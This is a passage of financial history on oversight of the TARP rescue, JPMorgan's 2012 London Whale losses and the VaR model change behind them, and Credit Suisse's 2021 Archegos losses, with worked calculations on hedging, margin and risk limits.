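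The valuation could still be right despite the profit on the banks. Someone who insures a house for half the usual premium has charged too little, even if the house doesn't burn down and the insurer makes money. Investors priced the shares low in 2008 because the banks might fail. Most of them survived, partly because the government also guaranteed or insured $4.4 trillion of financial assets at one point.

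Even this quick study came too late to inform the largest decision, because Congress had released the second $350 billion of TARP money on January 15, 2009, three weeks before the Panel published. But senators heard the result while the new administration was considering whether to ask for more money, and Government Executive's *Oversight board* (2009) described it as further ammunition for critics of the rescue.

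### What Treasury changed and what it ignored

The Panel had its clearest effect on the prices banks paid Treasury for their warrants. Banks that repaid Treasury could also buy back their warrants, and in July 2009 the Panel reported that the first 11 banks to do so had paid only 66% of what it estimated the warrants were worth. Ted Kaufman, a former senator who succeeded Warren as chair, writes in *TARP Oversight* (Kaufman, 2011) that Treasury changed its approach, partly because of the Panel's pressure, and that later sales brought in 103% of the estimated value.

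Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway. The first 11 banks were small, Treasury was only starting to sell, and the Panel's estimates left out discounts that Treasury applied to warrants that were hard to trade. But if the $8.6 billion of returns that Kaufman mentions all came from the later sales, selling at 66% would have brought in about $3.1 billion less. Even if the Panel deserves credit for only 1% of that difference, its share is $31 million, almost three times what the Panel cost.

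The Panel had less success finding out how the banks used the money. It asked in its first report, in December 2008, but Treasury had paid the largest banks without requiring them to disclose this. Kaufman concluded that the public would never know. Treasury also announced a program to prevent three to four million foreclosures, but after several critical reports from the Panel, the program was on course to help only 700,000 to 800,000 homeowners. Treasury never formally announced a lower target.

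The Congressional Oversight Panel could not compel anyone to answer its questions. In March 2009 it wrote to Timothy Geithner, Paulson's successor, about its requests for information and for a public hearing (Congressional Oversight Panel, 2009). He appeared on April 21, nearly five months after the Panel first met. The valuation had worked largely because the valuers used public documents and market prices and needed nothing from Treasury, but people outside the banks and Treasury could not learn from public sources how a bank had spent its money.

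Regulators slowly adopted some of the Panel's advice on bank stress tests. The Panel had recommended repeating the 2009 tests if the economy was worse than the tests' adverse scenario. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the scenario's 8.9%, but the Federal Reserve did not announce another round until November 2010. It planned to keep those results private. The Dodd-Frank Act now requires yearly tests with published summaries. The Panel had argued for regular testing, but so had others, including Geithner.

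### SIGTARP's audits and criminal cases

SIGTARP also began by asking where the money had gone. Neil Barofsky, the first special inspector general, pressed the banks themselves to account for it. In February 2009 the Panel called on Treasury and the White House budget office to help him instead of hindering him.

SIGTARP audited programs for waste and to judge whether they worked. It found that state agencies had wasted $11 million of TARP housing money on a Mercedes-Benz, parties, barbecues and other perks. Massad cited a more favorable audit, which found that the rescue of Citigroup had achieved its main goal of restoring confidence.

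SIGTARP ran criminal investigations, which neither the Panel nor the Commission did. In one late case, prosecutors charged the owner of a Detroit demolition firm with billing the city over $1.5 million for dirt that had cost him nothing and came from contaminated sites. TARP had paid over $700,000 of that amount. The *Letter from the Special Inspector General* in SIGTARP's final quarterly report, which covers the last months of 2023, lists more than $11.4 billion recovered and 476 defendants prosecuted, 328 of whom were sentenced to prison, including 75 bankers. Investigations also led to enforcement actions against 25 companies and other organizations. These are the office's own claims, and it shares the credit with the Justice Department and other prosecutors.

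SIGTARP recovered most of its money late. By July 2015 it had recovered $1.58 billion, according to National Mortgage Professional's *SIGTARP Recovers $1.58 Billion to Date* (2015), or 14% of the final figure. If Congress had closed the office after five or six years, it would have lost most of the benefit. SIGTARP stayed open until the last TARP investment had been repaid, and closed in 2024. A similar office, the special inspector general for pandemic spending, closed at the end of March 2025 with about 40 cases unfinished because Congress failed to renew its authority, as Government Executive's *End of pandemic inspector general's office could hurt ongoing efforts to enforce* (2025) reports.

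SIGTARP could punish someone who lied to get TARP money, but Treasury broke no law by paying $100 for every $66 worth of securities. GAO, Congress's audit office, approved TARP's accounts in all 15 years, but a financial audit checks whether accounts are fairly stated, not whether purchases were good value.

### Why the Inquiry Commission split

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had the strongest powers to get evidence about the crisis itself. By its own account, it could compel witnesses to appear and require any federal agency to hand over information, even confidential material. Much of the evidence on the collapse of AAA ratings, and on what the heads of Citigroup and AIG knew in 2007, comes from its interviews and documents. It published nearly 2,000 documents and more than 300 interviews so that outsiders could check its conclusions.

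The ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission disagreed about what caused the crisis. The six Democratic appointees concluded that it was avoidable and blamed weak regulation, failures of corporate governance and excessive borrowing. Three of the four Republican appointees listed ten causes, including a worldwide credit bubble, and denied that tighter American regulation would have prevented the crisis. They pointed out that banks had also failed in European countries with different rules. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed US government housing policy in his own dissent. The other three called single-cause explanations "too simplistic".

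Investigators could learn from interviews when an executive heard about a position, but part of the disagreement was about questions they could not settle with interviews or subpoenas, such as what would have happened under stricter rules.

Politics also mattered, because a finding that weak regulation caused the crisis would support the Dodd-Frank Act, which Republicans wanted to repeal. Congress had passed the law in July 2010, six months before the Commission reported. The day after Republicans won the House that November, Wallison e-mailed a fellow Republican on the Commission that their separate statements should not make it harder for the new majority to change or repeal the law. The e-mail appears in *An Examination of Attacks Against the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff. The Democratic staff had their own reasons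 to publish it, since they were answering Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman who had accused the Commission of mismanaging its money and hiring partisan staff, charges they called largely unsubstantiated.

How Congress chose the Commission's members probably made a split more likely. In September 2009 the law professor Patricia McCoy warned that the Commission was "stacked toward former politicians" who might favor particular explanations (Scott, 2009, *Financial crisis panel gets to work*). But party leaders had also chosen the Panel's members, and the Panel adopted its final report 5–0. The Panel's task was easier in one respect. Criticism of Treasury didn't clearly help either party, because a Republican administration had started TARP and a Democratic one had continued it. The Panel also spent much of its time on questions with numerical answers, such as what a warrant was worth,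 while the Commission had to decide who was to blame.

### Watching decisions and explaining them

Issa complained that Congress had passed its reform before its own Commission finished. The criticism is fair, because Congress had set the Commission's original deadline for December 2010 and then legislated without waiting, so the report had little chance to shape the main law on the subject. The Commission's lasting value is its archive, now at Stanford University and the National Archives.

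The Panel could still influence what Treasury did next, because Treasury was making new decisions every month. But it could not stop a purchase or set a price, so it depended on publicity. Publicity seems to have worked for the warrants, where Treasury could get more money for taxpayers with little harm to its other aims. It did not work for foreclosures, where meeting the target would have required a very different program. Limiting such a body's powers during a panic is also defensible, since a veto by five part-time members could have delayed a rescue that Treasury needed to carry out in days.

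An overseer working during the events also depends more on records that the managers control. In early 2011 Treasury redesigned its website and broke nearly a thousand links in the Panel's reports. It also removed a TARP contract with the lender GMAC. The Panel complained, and Treasury promised to fix the problems.

The Commission's subpoena power would have helped the Panel get documents that Treasury already had. But Kaufman testified that in some cases nobody had collected data on how banks used the money, so a subpoena could not have produced it. Congress could have required banks to report their use of the money as a condition of receiving it, but it had to set that condition before Treasury paid them.

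## The London Whale, 2012: a risk model changed while limits were being broken

JPMorgan Chase came out of the financial crisis with a strong reputation for managing risk, but in 2012 it lost at least $6.2 billion on a single portfolio of credit derivatives. Early that year the portfolio broke a value-at-risk (VaR) limit, and the bank's managers responded by changing how they calculated VaR.

The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which draws on nearly 90,000 documents and recorded phone calls. The four London employees most involved refused to be interviewed, and the Senate could not subpoena them because they lived abroad. Their side of the story comes mostly from their e-mails, calls and the bank's notes of its own interviews.

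### How a hedge tripled in size

The bank had more deposits than it lent out, and its Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the surplus of about $350 billion, much of it conservatively. In 2006 the CIO also began trading credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a company defaults, in what it later called the synthetic credit portfolio. Most of the big positions were in indices, which are baskets of swaps on many companies. The portfolio was originally meant to offset losses on the bank's loans if many companies defaulted. But the bank could not show the subcommittee any document from the portfolio's first five years specifying which loans it was hedging or how large the hedge should be.

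During 2011 the portfolio's net face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion. In December the bank told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily and that regulators use to set a bank's capital. The obvious way was to sell, but Bruno Iksil, the London trader who ran the portfolio, estimated in January that shrinking it could cost $590 million. The CIO instead kept the protection it had bought and offset it by selling protection on other indices.

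Two such positions offset each other only while their prices move in the expected proportion. Suppose a trader has bought protection on $10 billion of risky companies' debt and sold it on $40 billion of safer companies' debt, all for four years. If the yearly price of protection falls by 0.40 percentage points for the risky companies and 0.10 points for the safer ones, the trader loses about $160 million on the first position (0.40% × 4 years × $10 billion) and gains about $160 million on the second. If the price for the safer companies falls by only 0.05 points, the gain is about $80 million, and the trader loses about $80 million overall even though no company has defaulted.

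By the end of March 2012 the portfolio's net face value was $157 billion, so a 1% loss would be almost $1.6 billion. Its trades were moving prices, and rivals called the unknown trader the London Whale. On March 1 Achilles Macris, who ran the CIO's London office, wrote that if it had to reduce the portfolio, "we will not be able to defend our positions." Like LTCM, the CIO could not sell much without pushing down the value of what it still held. On March 23 Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, ordered the traders to stop trading.

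The portfolio was also no longer a hedge, because the bank had now sold more protection through it than it had bought. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale F* (Zeissler, Girardi and Metrick, 2019) describes an analysis that reached Jamie Dimon, the bank's chairman and chief executive, on April 11. It showed that the portfolio would lose $918 million if the price of protection rose by half, when a hedge against defaults should make money. Two days later Dimon dismissed press reports about the trades as a "tempest in a teapot".

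### January 2012, day by day

The limits applied to one-day VaR at 95%. The CIO's limit was $95 million and the whole bank's was $125 million.

- January 10: The daily report put the CIO's VaR at $88 million and the bank's at $123 million. Peter Weiland, the CIO's senior market risk officer, told Drew that the increase came from new purchases of protection.
- January 12: Javier Martin-Artajo, Iksil's supervisor, disputed this. He wrote that a new model put VaR at about $70 million and that he hoped to get it approved "as we speak".
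- January 16: The CIO broke its limit and pushed the bank over its own. The bank's breach lasted four days.
- January 20: Risk staff notified Dimon and the other top executives of the fourth day. The notice promised that the new model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million.
- January 23: Risk staff asked for a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. Dimon and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, each replied "I approve." The CIO's limit went up to $105 million.
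- January 27: The CIO was over its temporary limit too. Staff agreed to start using the new model before its review was complete, provided the January tests looked all right.
- January 30: The bank approved the model and applied it from January 27. For that day the old model gave the CIO a VaR of $132 million, and the new one gave $66 million.
- January 31: Iksil told Martin-Artajo that he had set up the portfolio to earn income by selling protection.

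The subcommittee found no significant action to reduce VaR in those weeks other than changing the model. A London risk officer, Keith Stephan, calculated that each extra $1 billion of one index added about $1 million to VaR. At that rate, the temporary increase in the bank's limit allowed about $15 billion more of the index. Dimon said he would normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk staff.

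The traders' one good argument was that the old model overstated risk. Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who designed the new model, pointed out that the bank's losses had not exceeded its VaR on any day in the previous year. They should have done so on twelve or thirteen days. If each day had an independent 5% chance of a larger loss, the chance of having none in 250 days would be about 1 in 370,000. So the old model probably did overstate risk for the bank as a whole in a calm year, but that does not show it overstated the risk of one portfolio that had grown more than tenfold.

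The model changes were meant to reduce risk-weighted assets as well as improve accuracy. On December 22 Martin-Artajo had sent Drew a plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion from changing models. He listed the reduction he wanted from each change, although Hagan had not yet finished all the models.

### A sum instead of an average

Hagan had never designed a VaR model before. He worked for the traders' side of the business and ran the model himself, typing figures into several spreadsheets each day. The model needed to know how much hazard rates moved from day to day. A hazard rate is the chance of default that the price of protection implies, for example 2% a year. Hagan meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%:

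Intended: (2.2 − 2.0) ÷ 2.1 = 9.5%

Actual: (2.2 − 2.0) ÷ 4.2 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out half as large as it should have been, which also halved the measured volatility used to calculate VaR. The bank's task force concluded in its January 2013 report that the error "likely had the effect of muting volatility by a factor of two". According to Dear Analyst's *Breaking down an Excel error that led to a $6.2B loss* (2020), which quotes the task force, staff discovered the error only after they had decided to abandon the model. The bank went back to the old model in May 2012.

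The CIO's VaR fell by exactly half, which was a good reason to check for a misplaced factor of two, but nobody seems to have done so. Hagan thought his model generally gave figures about 20% lower than the old one, and was very surprised when investigators told him about the 50% drop. A 20% drop would have left the VaR at about $106 million on January 27, still above the CIO's normal limit.

The headline claim that a spreadsheet error cost JPMorgan $6.2 billion is overstated. The portfolio was already large and losing money in January, and the traders also broke limits that did not depend on Hagan's spreadsheets.

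### The other warnings

From January through April, the CIO exceeded its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times, or nearly three times a day. In the first quarter, it exceeded all five kinds it used: VaR, two measures of sensitivity to the price of protection, a stress test and a cap on losses.

| Warning | What it showed | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | CIO and bank limits both broken in January | Dimon, other top executives, CIO managers, the regulator | Raised the limits, then changed the model |
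| Loss if the yearly price of protection rises by 0.01 points | Double the limit in January, over eleven times the limit by mid-April | Bank and CIO managers, risk staff, traders, the regulator | Let the breaches continue |
| Comprehensive risk measure | A possible loss of $6.3 billion in a year | Weiland on March 2, Drew and Hogan on March 7 | The CIO disputed the figure |
| Traders' own spreadsheet of valuations | $432 million of losses left out by March 16 | The traders; Drew said she first learned of it in July | The traders kept using favorable prices |

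The comprehensive risk measure estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe stress. It was just under $2 billion on January 4 and $3.2 billion on January 18. Technical problems then stopped the calculations for five weeks, and the figure for February 22 was $6.3 billion. Weiland told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked like "garbage". C.S. Venkatakrishnan, the head of the bank's model group, replied that the model hadn't changed and that $33 billion of new positions explained the increase. The CIO still bought $40 billion more in March.

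The estimate was close to the final loss of $6.2 billion partly by coincidence, because the measure describes a disaster in the credit markets and the actual loss came in fairly calm conditions. Hagan also had reason to call it "madness" to trust a model's estimate of one-in-a-thousand events. But the managers should have taken it seriously when the figure tripled in seven weeks.

The traders also changed how they valued their positions. Dealers quote a range of prices for a credit default swap, from what they will pay to what they will charge. The CIO had valued its positions near the middle of that range, but from late January it moved toward whichever end made its losses look smaller. In a recorded call, Iksil told Julien Grout, the junior trader who entered the prices, that "it's getting idiotic." For five days in March, Grout kept a spreadsheet of the difference between the reported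 values and the midpoints. It showed that the CIO had reported losses of $161 million for the year, when midpoint prices would have given $593 million.

By the end of March the difference was $512 million, which was only a third of 1% of the portfolio's face value. The position was so large that the traders could hide half a billion dollars without using a price that looked absurd. On April 10, the first trading day after the press reports, the CIO reported a loss of $6 million and, 90 minutes later, one of $400 million.

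JPMorgan's investment bank held some of the same contracts and valued them at the midpoint. The CIO's trading partners noticed the difference and demanded more collateral, and the disputed sum reached $690 million. The bank's controller still largely accepted the CIO's prices after reviewing them in May. The bank reversed that decision only after investigators had listened to the traders' calls, and in July it added $660 million to its first-quarter losses.

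### What reached the board and the regulator

The board's risk policy committee heard little of this. The CIO had described its portfolios to the committee in 2010. Zeissler and colleagues note that a similar presentation to the board in March 2012 classified the credit portfolio as having a "shorter" investment horizon, which gave little warning of the danger. The directors believed the dangers "weren't elevated", according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*. Dimon, who chaired the board, did know about the broken VaR limit because he had approved the increase himself.

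The CIO's risk managers saw their job as describing risks and left Drew to enforce the limits. The CIO's risk committee rarely met and normally included no one from outside the office. Hogan, who had recently become chief risk officer, said he was concentrating on the consumer business.

The bank gave investors a misleading measure of the CIO's risk. On April 13 it reported that the CIO's average VaR in the first quarter was $67 million, $3 million more than in the previous quarter, without mentioning the new model. Four weeks later it went back to the old model and revised the first-quarter figure to $129 million.

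The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal regulator, knew more than the investors. In routine reports, the bank told it about the broken limits as they happened, the new model and the 44% reduction. The subcommittee found no evidence that anyone at the OCC analyzed the breaches or asked what trading had caused them. The bank also misled the OCC. In late January it said it planned to shrink the portfolio, then tripled it. In February and March it left CIO performance data out of its standard reports and did not send a new management report on time. The OCC noticed what was missing only after the press reports of April 6. It asked questions, accepted the bank's assurances and considered the matter closed by the end of the month.

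A missing report should be easier to act on than a complicated one, since an examiner needs only a list of what is due. The OCC failed mainly by not acting on what it knew, although the bank withheld some of the information the OCC needed. The executives who knew about the broken limits also failed mainly by not acting, while the rest of the board was mostly not told.

### The guidance already in force

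In April 2011, nine months before the model change, the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued guidance on model risk. SR 11-7, which regulators replaced in 2026, told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who were independent of the model's developers and had enough influence to get it changed. Banks were to validate models before using them, keep checking them afterwards and compare their results with actual outcomes. The guidance also warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk.

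JPMorgan's separate model review group identified the main practical weakness, a manual spreadsheet process that it called "error prone." The group asked for automation but set no firm date and did not follow up, and the CIO never automated the process. The reviewers did only limited tests against past results because the CIO lacked the data, and they never compared the new model's figures with the old one's. Martin-Artajo had told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" in model validation. The bank's task force found some evidence that the group sped up its review as a result and may have been more willing to overlook flaws.

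The bank carried out the kind of review that SR 11-7 describes, but began using the model before fixing the faults the review had found. The OCC, which had helped write the guidance, received copies of e-mails about the change and asked no questions about it. In November 2012 the OCC called the bank's management of its VaR models "an unsafe and unsound banking practice". SR 11-7 was mainly about whether a model is sound, so following it would probably have caught the spreadsheet error but would not necessarily have led anyone to lower the limit when a sound new model gave lower figures.

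### The bank's account, the penalties and Iksil's version

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation "poor". The bank told the subcommittee that it had worked on the new model for more than a year to meet new international standards, not to give the traders room for more risk. But Dimon conceded to Congress that the model had "allowed them to take more risk". The bank also partly blamed a lack of suitable limits. This defense is weak because the traders had broken every limit they had, but it has some merit because its investment bank capped the size of positions in the same instruments and the CIO did not.

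The bank's task force was less critical of Dimon. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force's view of the chief executive matched what Dimon had already concluded about himself. The board held Dimon ultimately responsible and cut his pay from $23 million to $11.5 million, as JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) records. The bank still made a record profit of $21.3 billion in 2012.

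In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to the SEC, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and admitted to the SEC that it had broken securities law. The SEC found that senior managers had not told the board's audit committee what they knew about the valuation problems. That October JPMorgan paid the CFTC another $100 million. Shareholders, who had already borne the trading loss, also bore the penalties, which came to about 5% of the previous year's profit.

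Most of the cases against individuals failed. In 2013 American prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and Grout with hiding losses, and Iksil agreed to testify in return for not being prosecuted. Spain refused to extradite Martin-Artajo, and Grout stayed in France. In July 2017 prosecutors dropped the charges, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony after his recent public statements. The SEC dropped its case the next month. The British regulator fined Macris £792,900 in 2016 for not being open with it about the portfolio.

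Iksil says that senior managers initiated, approved and monitored the strategy and that he carried it out on their instructions. The documents support much of this. Macris approved the strategy, and Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012) reports that CIO executives and risk managers met every Thursday to discuss the unit's trades. Iksil also objected to the valuations at the time. But he had more freedom than his account suggests. On January 31 he told Martin-Artajo how he had set up the portfolio and added, "I hope I did right."

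### When the limit depends on the model

A manager who exceeds a limit on modeled risk can get back under it by selling positions or by changing the model. At JPMorgan, changing the model cost less than selling, but it replaced a clear warning with a misleading measure of risk. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, also changed its risk assumptions when they produced unwelcome results.

Banks have to update their risk models, because markets change and some models are wrong. JPMorgan used at least four VaR models for the credit portfolio between January 2012 and April 2013, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013). One of those changes lowered the whole bank's VaR by about 20%. The subcommittee saw this as part of a pattern, but a lower figure alone doesn't prove manipulation. A change is more suspicious when the people who broke the limit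 design the new model and want it approved within days.

The bank could have kept the allowed risk the same by adjusting the limit in proportion:

New limit = old limit × new VaR ÷ old VaR = $95 million × 66 ÷ 132 = $47.5 million

The CIO would then still have been over its limit on January 30, whether or not the new model was right. Staff recommended a lower limit of $70 million, but the bank never adopted it. Even that limit might not have helped much, because on April 6, with the portfolio at about three times its December size, the CIO's VaR was $68 million under the new model, compared with $192 million under the old one.

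A limit on face value is harder to avoid than one based on a risk model. If the bank had capped the portfolio's net face value at $60 billion, no change of model could have brought a $157 billion position within the limit. Such a cap is crude, because it treats protection on safe and risky companies alike, and traders can still argue about which positions offset each other. In March 2012 Hagan proposed dividing positions between two capital formulas in whatever way gave the lowest total capital requirement. He thought the rules were so arbitrary that the bank should look for the best result, and a colleague advised him not to put such things in e-mail.

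The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any model change that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. JPMorgan's directors asked for regular reports to the risk policy committee on model approvals and broken limits. In January 2012, such a report would have shown them that the CIO had broken its limit and that its VaR had halved in a day without any large sale, and they could have asked why even if they did not understand hazard rates.

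## Archegos, 2021: warnings that were seen and not acted on

In 2020, Credit Suisse staff mostly let a client, Archegos Capital Management, stay over the bank's risk limits, whereas JPMorgan's managers had changed a model in 2012 to get back under a limit they had broken. Archegos was the family office of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, which means it invested his family's own money. When it failed to pay its banks in March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, more than half of the banks' total losses. That was more than 340 times the roughly $16 million Credit Suisse had earned from Archegos in 2020.

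Four directors from Credit Suisse's group had the law firm Paul, Weiss investigate. The resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) found that the bank had the systems it needed to detect the danger, and that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous." The directors had an interest in a finding that blamed people below the board, but the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor, later reached similar conclusions about the managers in its *Final Notice* (2023).

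### How a total return swap works

A total return swap gives a client the gains and losses on a share the client does not own. If Archegos wanted to bet on $100 million of a company's shares, the bank promised to pay it any rise in their value, and Archegos promised to pay the bank interest plus any fall. The bank usually bought the shares itself, so that its gains and losses on them offset what it owed or was owed on the swap. It could then lose money only if the shares fell and Archegos could not pay.

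Initial margin protects the bank against that. From 2019 Credit Suisse's standard rate for Archegos was 7.5%, or $7.5 million on $100 million of shares. If Archegos stopped paying, a 7.5% fall in the shares would use up the margin. After a 30% fall:

Loss to the bank = $30 million − $7.5 million = $22.5 million

With a margin of 20%, the bank would lose $10 million.

The bank's protection also shrank as the shares rose, because the margin stayed fixed in dollars for the life of the swap, typically two years. If the shares doubled to $200 million, Archegos could withdraw its $100 million gain, and the same $7.5 million would cover only 3.75% of the position. If the shares then fell 30%, the bank would lose $52.5 million. In September 2020 the bank's technical staff proposed a fix that would have cost about $150,000. The bank had not funded it when Archegos defaulted, and Archegos would also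 have had to agree to the higher margin.

Hwang could build very large positions this way without the market noticing, because these swaps were exempt from public reporting and family offices disclose less than hedge funds. He spread the trades across at least seven banks. On the evening before the default, Archegos told them it had $120 billion of positions and $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money.

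No bank saw Archegos's whole portfolio, just as no lender had seen all of LTCM's. But Credit Suisse could have made a fair guess, because Archegos had repeatedly said that its holdings there were representative of those at its other banks. In December 2020 Archegos reported that its five largest holdings came to 175% of its capital, which was then between $6 billion and $8 billion. It therefore had $10.5 billion to $14 billion in the shares of five companies, while its three largest swap positions with Credit Suisse came to $4.4 billion.

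### Why the bank lowered the margin

Hwang's previous hedge fund pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, and a Hong Kong tribunal later banned him from trading there for four years. Credit Suisse kept him as a client. Its credit reviews listed "fraud risk" and poor risk management among Archegos's weaknesses, yet the bank raised Archegos's internal credit rating from B- in 2012 to BB- by 2016, partly because the firm's capital had grown.

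Until 2019 Archegos posted margin of about 20% on its swaps. It then asked to post less, arguing that another bank required less. The request was fairly reasonable at the time, because most of its swaps were bets that shares would fall, which partly offset the shares it held elsewhere in the bank. Staff calculated that the combined margin would still be almost three times the loss in a severe crash. They also obtained the right to demand more margin, and Archegos agreed to a higher rate on any position that grew too large to sell quickly.

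In 2020 Archegos turned the swaps into bets on rising shares, so the swaps added to the risk instead of reducing it. Credit Suisse did not restore the old margin rate, and it never charged the agreed extra margin for large positions. By September the average margin on the swaps was 5.9%.

### A year of broken limits

Two groups monitored Archegos. A risk team inside the business set the margins and dealt with the client. An independent credit risk department rated clients, set limits and could veto a risk it found unacceptable. From February 2020, the head of the business's risk team was a former salesman who had handled the Archegos account and had never worked in risk.

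The limits applied to two measures. The first, "potential exposure", was the most the bank should lose if a client defaulted, at 95% confidence, so like value at risk it left out the worst 5% of cases. The second was the loss in a crash that cut share prices by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones.

| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | $203 million | $20 million | Accepted the existing margins |
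| July 2020 | Crash scenario | $828 million | $250 million | Discussed a new margin system but did not introduce it |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | $528 million | $20 million | Refused some new trades and switched to a milder crash scenario |
| January 2021 | Potential exposure | $46 million | $20 million | Raised the limit to $50 million |
| February 2021 | Crash scenario | About $1.4 billion | $500 million | Asked for $750 million of margin and got $500 million |

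Archegos also broke the limit under the milder scenario, which assumed falls of 20% and 30%. In January 2021 the credit risk department cut Archegos's rating to B+, which put it in the bottom third of the bank's hedge fund clients, but raised both of its limits in the same review. The bank's guidance set a maximum potential exposure of $10 million for a B+ fund, a fifth of Archegos's new limit.

Staff had some reasons to be relaxed. Archegos had never missed a margin call, even when the pandemic hit markets in March 2020. The bank could end the swaps on any day, and Archegos held heavily traded shares in large companies. But the right to end a swap gives a bank little protection if it can't quickly sell the shares behind it. By January, Archegos itself estimated that selling everything would take two weeks to a month.

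The potential exposure figures were also unreliable. The bank had changed the model in January 2020, and several large figures had come from bad data, so staff got used to discounting high ones. The model could also underestimate exposure. On March 5, 2021, three weeks before the default, its estimate of the potential exposure to Archegos was about $220,000.

The crash scenarios had a different flaw. They assumed that all shares in a market fell together. At the bank's request, Archegos added almost $1 billion of bets against broad share indices in late 2020. These would have gained about $300 million in a 30% crash, so the measured risk dropped. But they offered little protection if only Archegos's few favorite shares collapsed, which is what happened. Even so, Archegos was far over its limit in the scenarios almost every week from July 2020, so faulty measurement can't be the main explanation.

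A better explanation is that the business did not want to lose the client. In September 2020 the credit analyst on the account wrote to his supervisor that the business's risk team "is run by a salesperson learning the role". The supervisor agreed that the team was not doing enough. But the department did not use its veto, and the next month it asked for a temporary increase in another limit, warning that a sudden demand for margin might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship".

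### The committee and the $2.4 billion

Credit Suisse had suffered a similar loss a year before Archegos defaulted. In March 2020 it lost $214 million on Malachite, a hedge fund that had earned it less than $7 million over the whole relationship. The bank's auditors found that staff had given too little weight to broken limits, had not raised the margin when they could, and had relied on margin that did not adjust to risk. The bank set up a committee of senior managers to review clients whose risk was large compared with the revenue they brought in.

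Archegos was on the agenda of the committee's first meeting, in September 2020. The members heard about its leverage and concentrated holdings. They decided to look at it again "at a future meeting" but set no date. One member later told Credit Suisse's investigators that the committee had no "teeth".

The obvious remedy was dynamic margin, which rises when a position grows or becomes harder to sell. The bank's system for this was ready in September 2020, but nobody put Archegos on the list of clients to switch to it until February 2021. That month the credit risk department wanted $1 billion of extra margin immediately. The head of the business's risk team replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The next day the bank's engineers told him that the rules already used for Archegos's other account at the bank would require $3 billion. The investigators found no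 sign that he passed this figure on. He had an analyst draft looser rules that required about $1.3 billion. He sent these to Archegos, which did not reply.

The committee discussed Archegos again on March 8. It learned that Archegos had $20 billion of swap positions with the bank, four times as much as the next largest client. It gave the business a couple of weeks to introduce dynamic margin, and told it to ask Archegos for $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. The $250 million was less than a fifth of what even the easier rules required.

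Archegos postponed or cancelled the calls about the new rules and began withdrawing its gains. Between March 11 and March 19 the bank paid it $2.4 billion, and both groups of risk staff approved every payment. They pointed out that the money legally belonged to Archegos, but the contract also let the bank raise the initial margin on three days' notice. If the bank had given notice on the day of the committee meeting, the extra margin would have been due on March 11, the day it paid out the first $740 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority found no evidence that anyone considered this.

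If Credit Suisse had kept the $2.4 billion, it would have lost about $3.1 billion, assuming nothing else changed. But keeping the money might have led Archegos to default earlier. Analysts in both groups had warned in February that if all the banks raised their margins at once, they could force Archegos to sell. An earlier default would still probably have cost Credit Suisse much less, since Archegos's positions there had grown from $9.5 billion in September to about $27 billion by March 23.

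On March 22 ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, announced a sale of new shares, and its share price began to fall. Two days later Archegos said it could not meet the next day's margin calls, which included more than $2.8 billion from Credit Suisse.

### What reached the board

Archegos appeared once in the board's papers, on page 47 of an appendix to a risk report in December 2020, on a slide with many other clients. The minutes record no discussion of it. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both said they first heard of Archegos on the evening of March 24, 2021.

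The investment bank's own chief risk officer co-chaired the committee, and the head of share trading was a member, but neither had told his boss about the warnings. The business that dealt with Archegos had two co-heads, and each believed that its American swap clients were not his responsibility. Both received a weekly report that had listed Archegos as a client to watch since November 2019.

The managers on the committee knew and did not act, which is the fourth failure of oversight, while the board's was the first, because nobody told it. The board could still have found out that the bank's limits were poorly enforced. After Malachite it had ordered an audit of how the bank handled such risks, and in October 2020 the auditors counted 1,004 limit breaches that were still open, on average about three months old. A director could have asked for a list of the largest breaches without knowing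 anything about swaps. Studies of board expertise would not have identified this weakness, because they measure what directors know and not whether anyone enforces the limits.

The board was also partly responsible for the state of the risk department. The department had 94 managing directors in 2019. By the end of March 2021, 37 of them had left, most involuntarily, as the bank cut costs.

### Banks that lost little

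Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported no significant losses.

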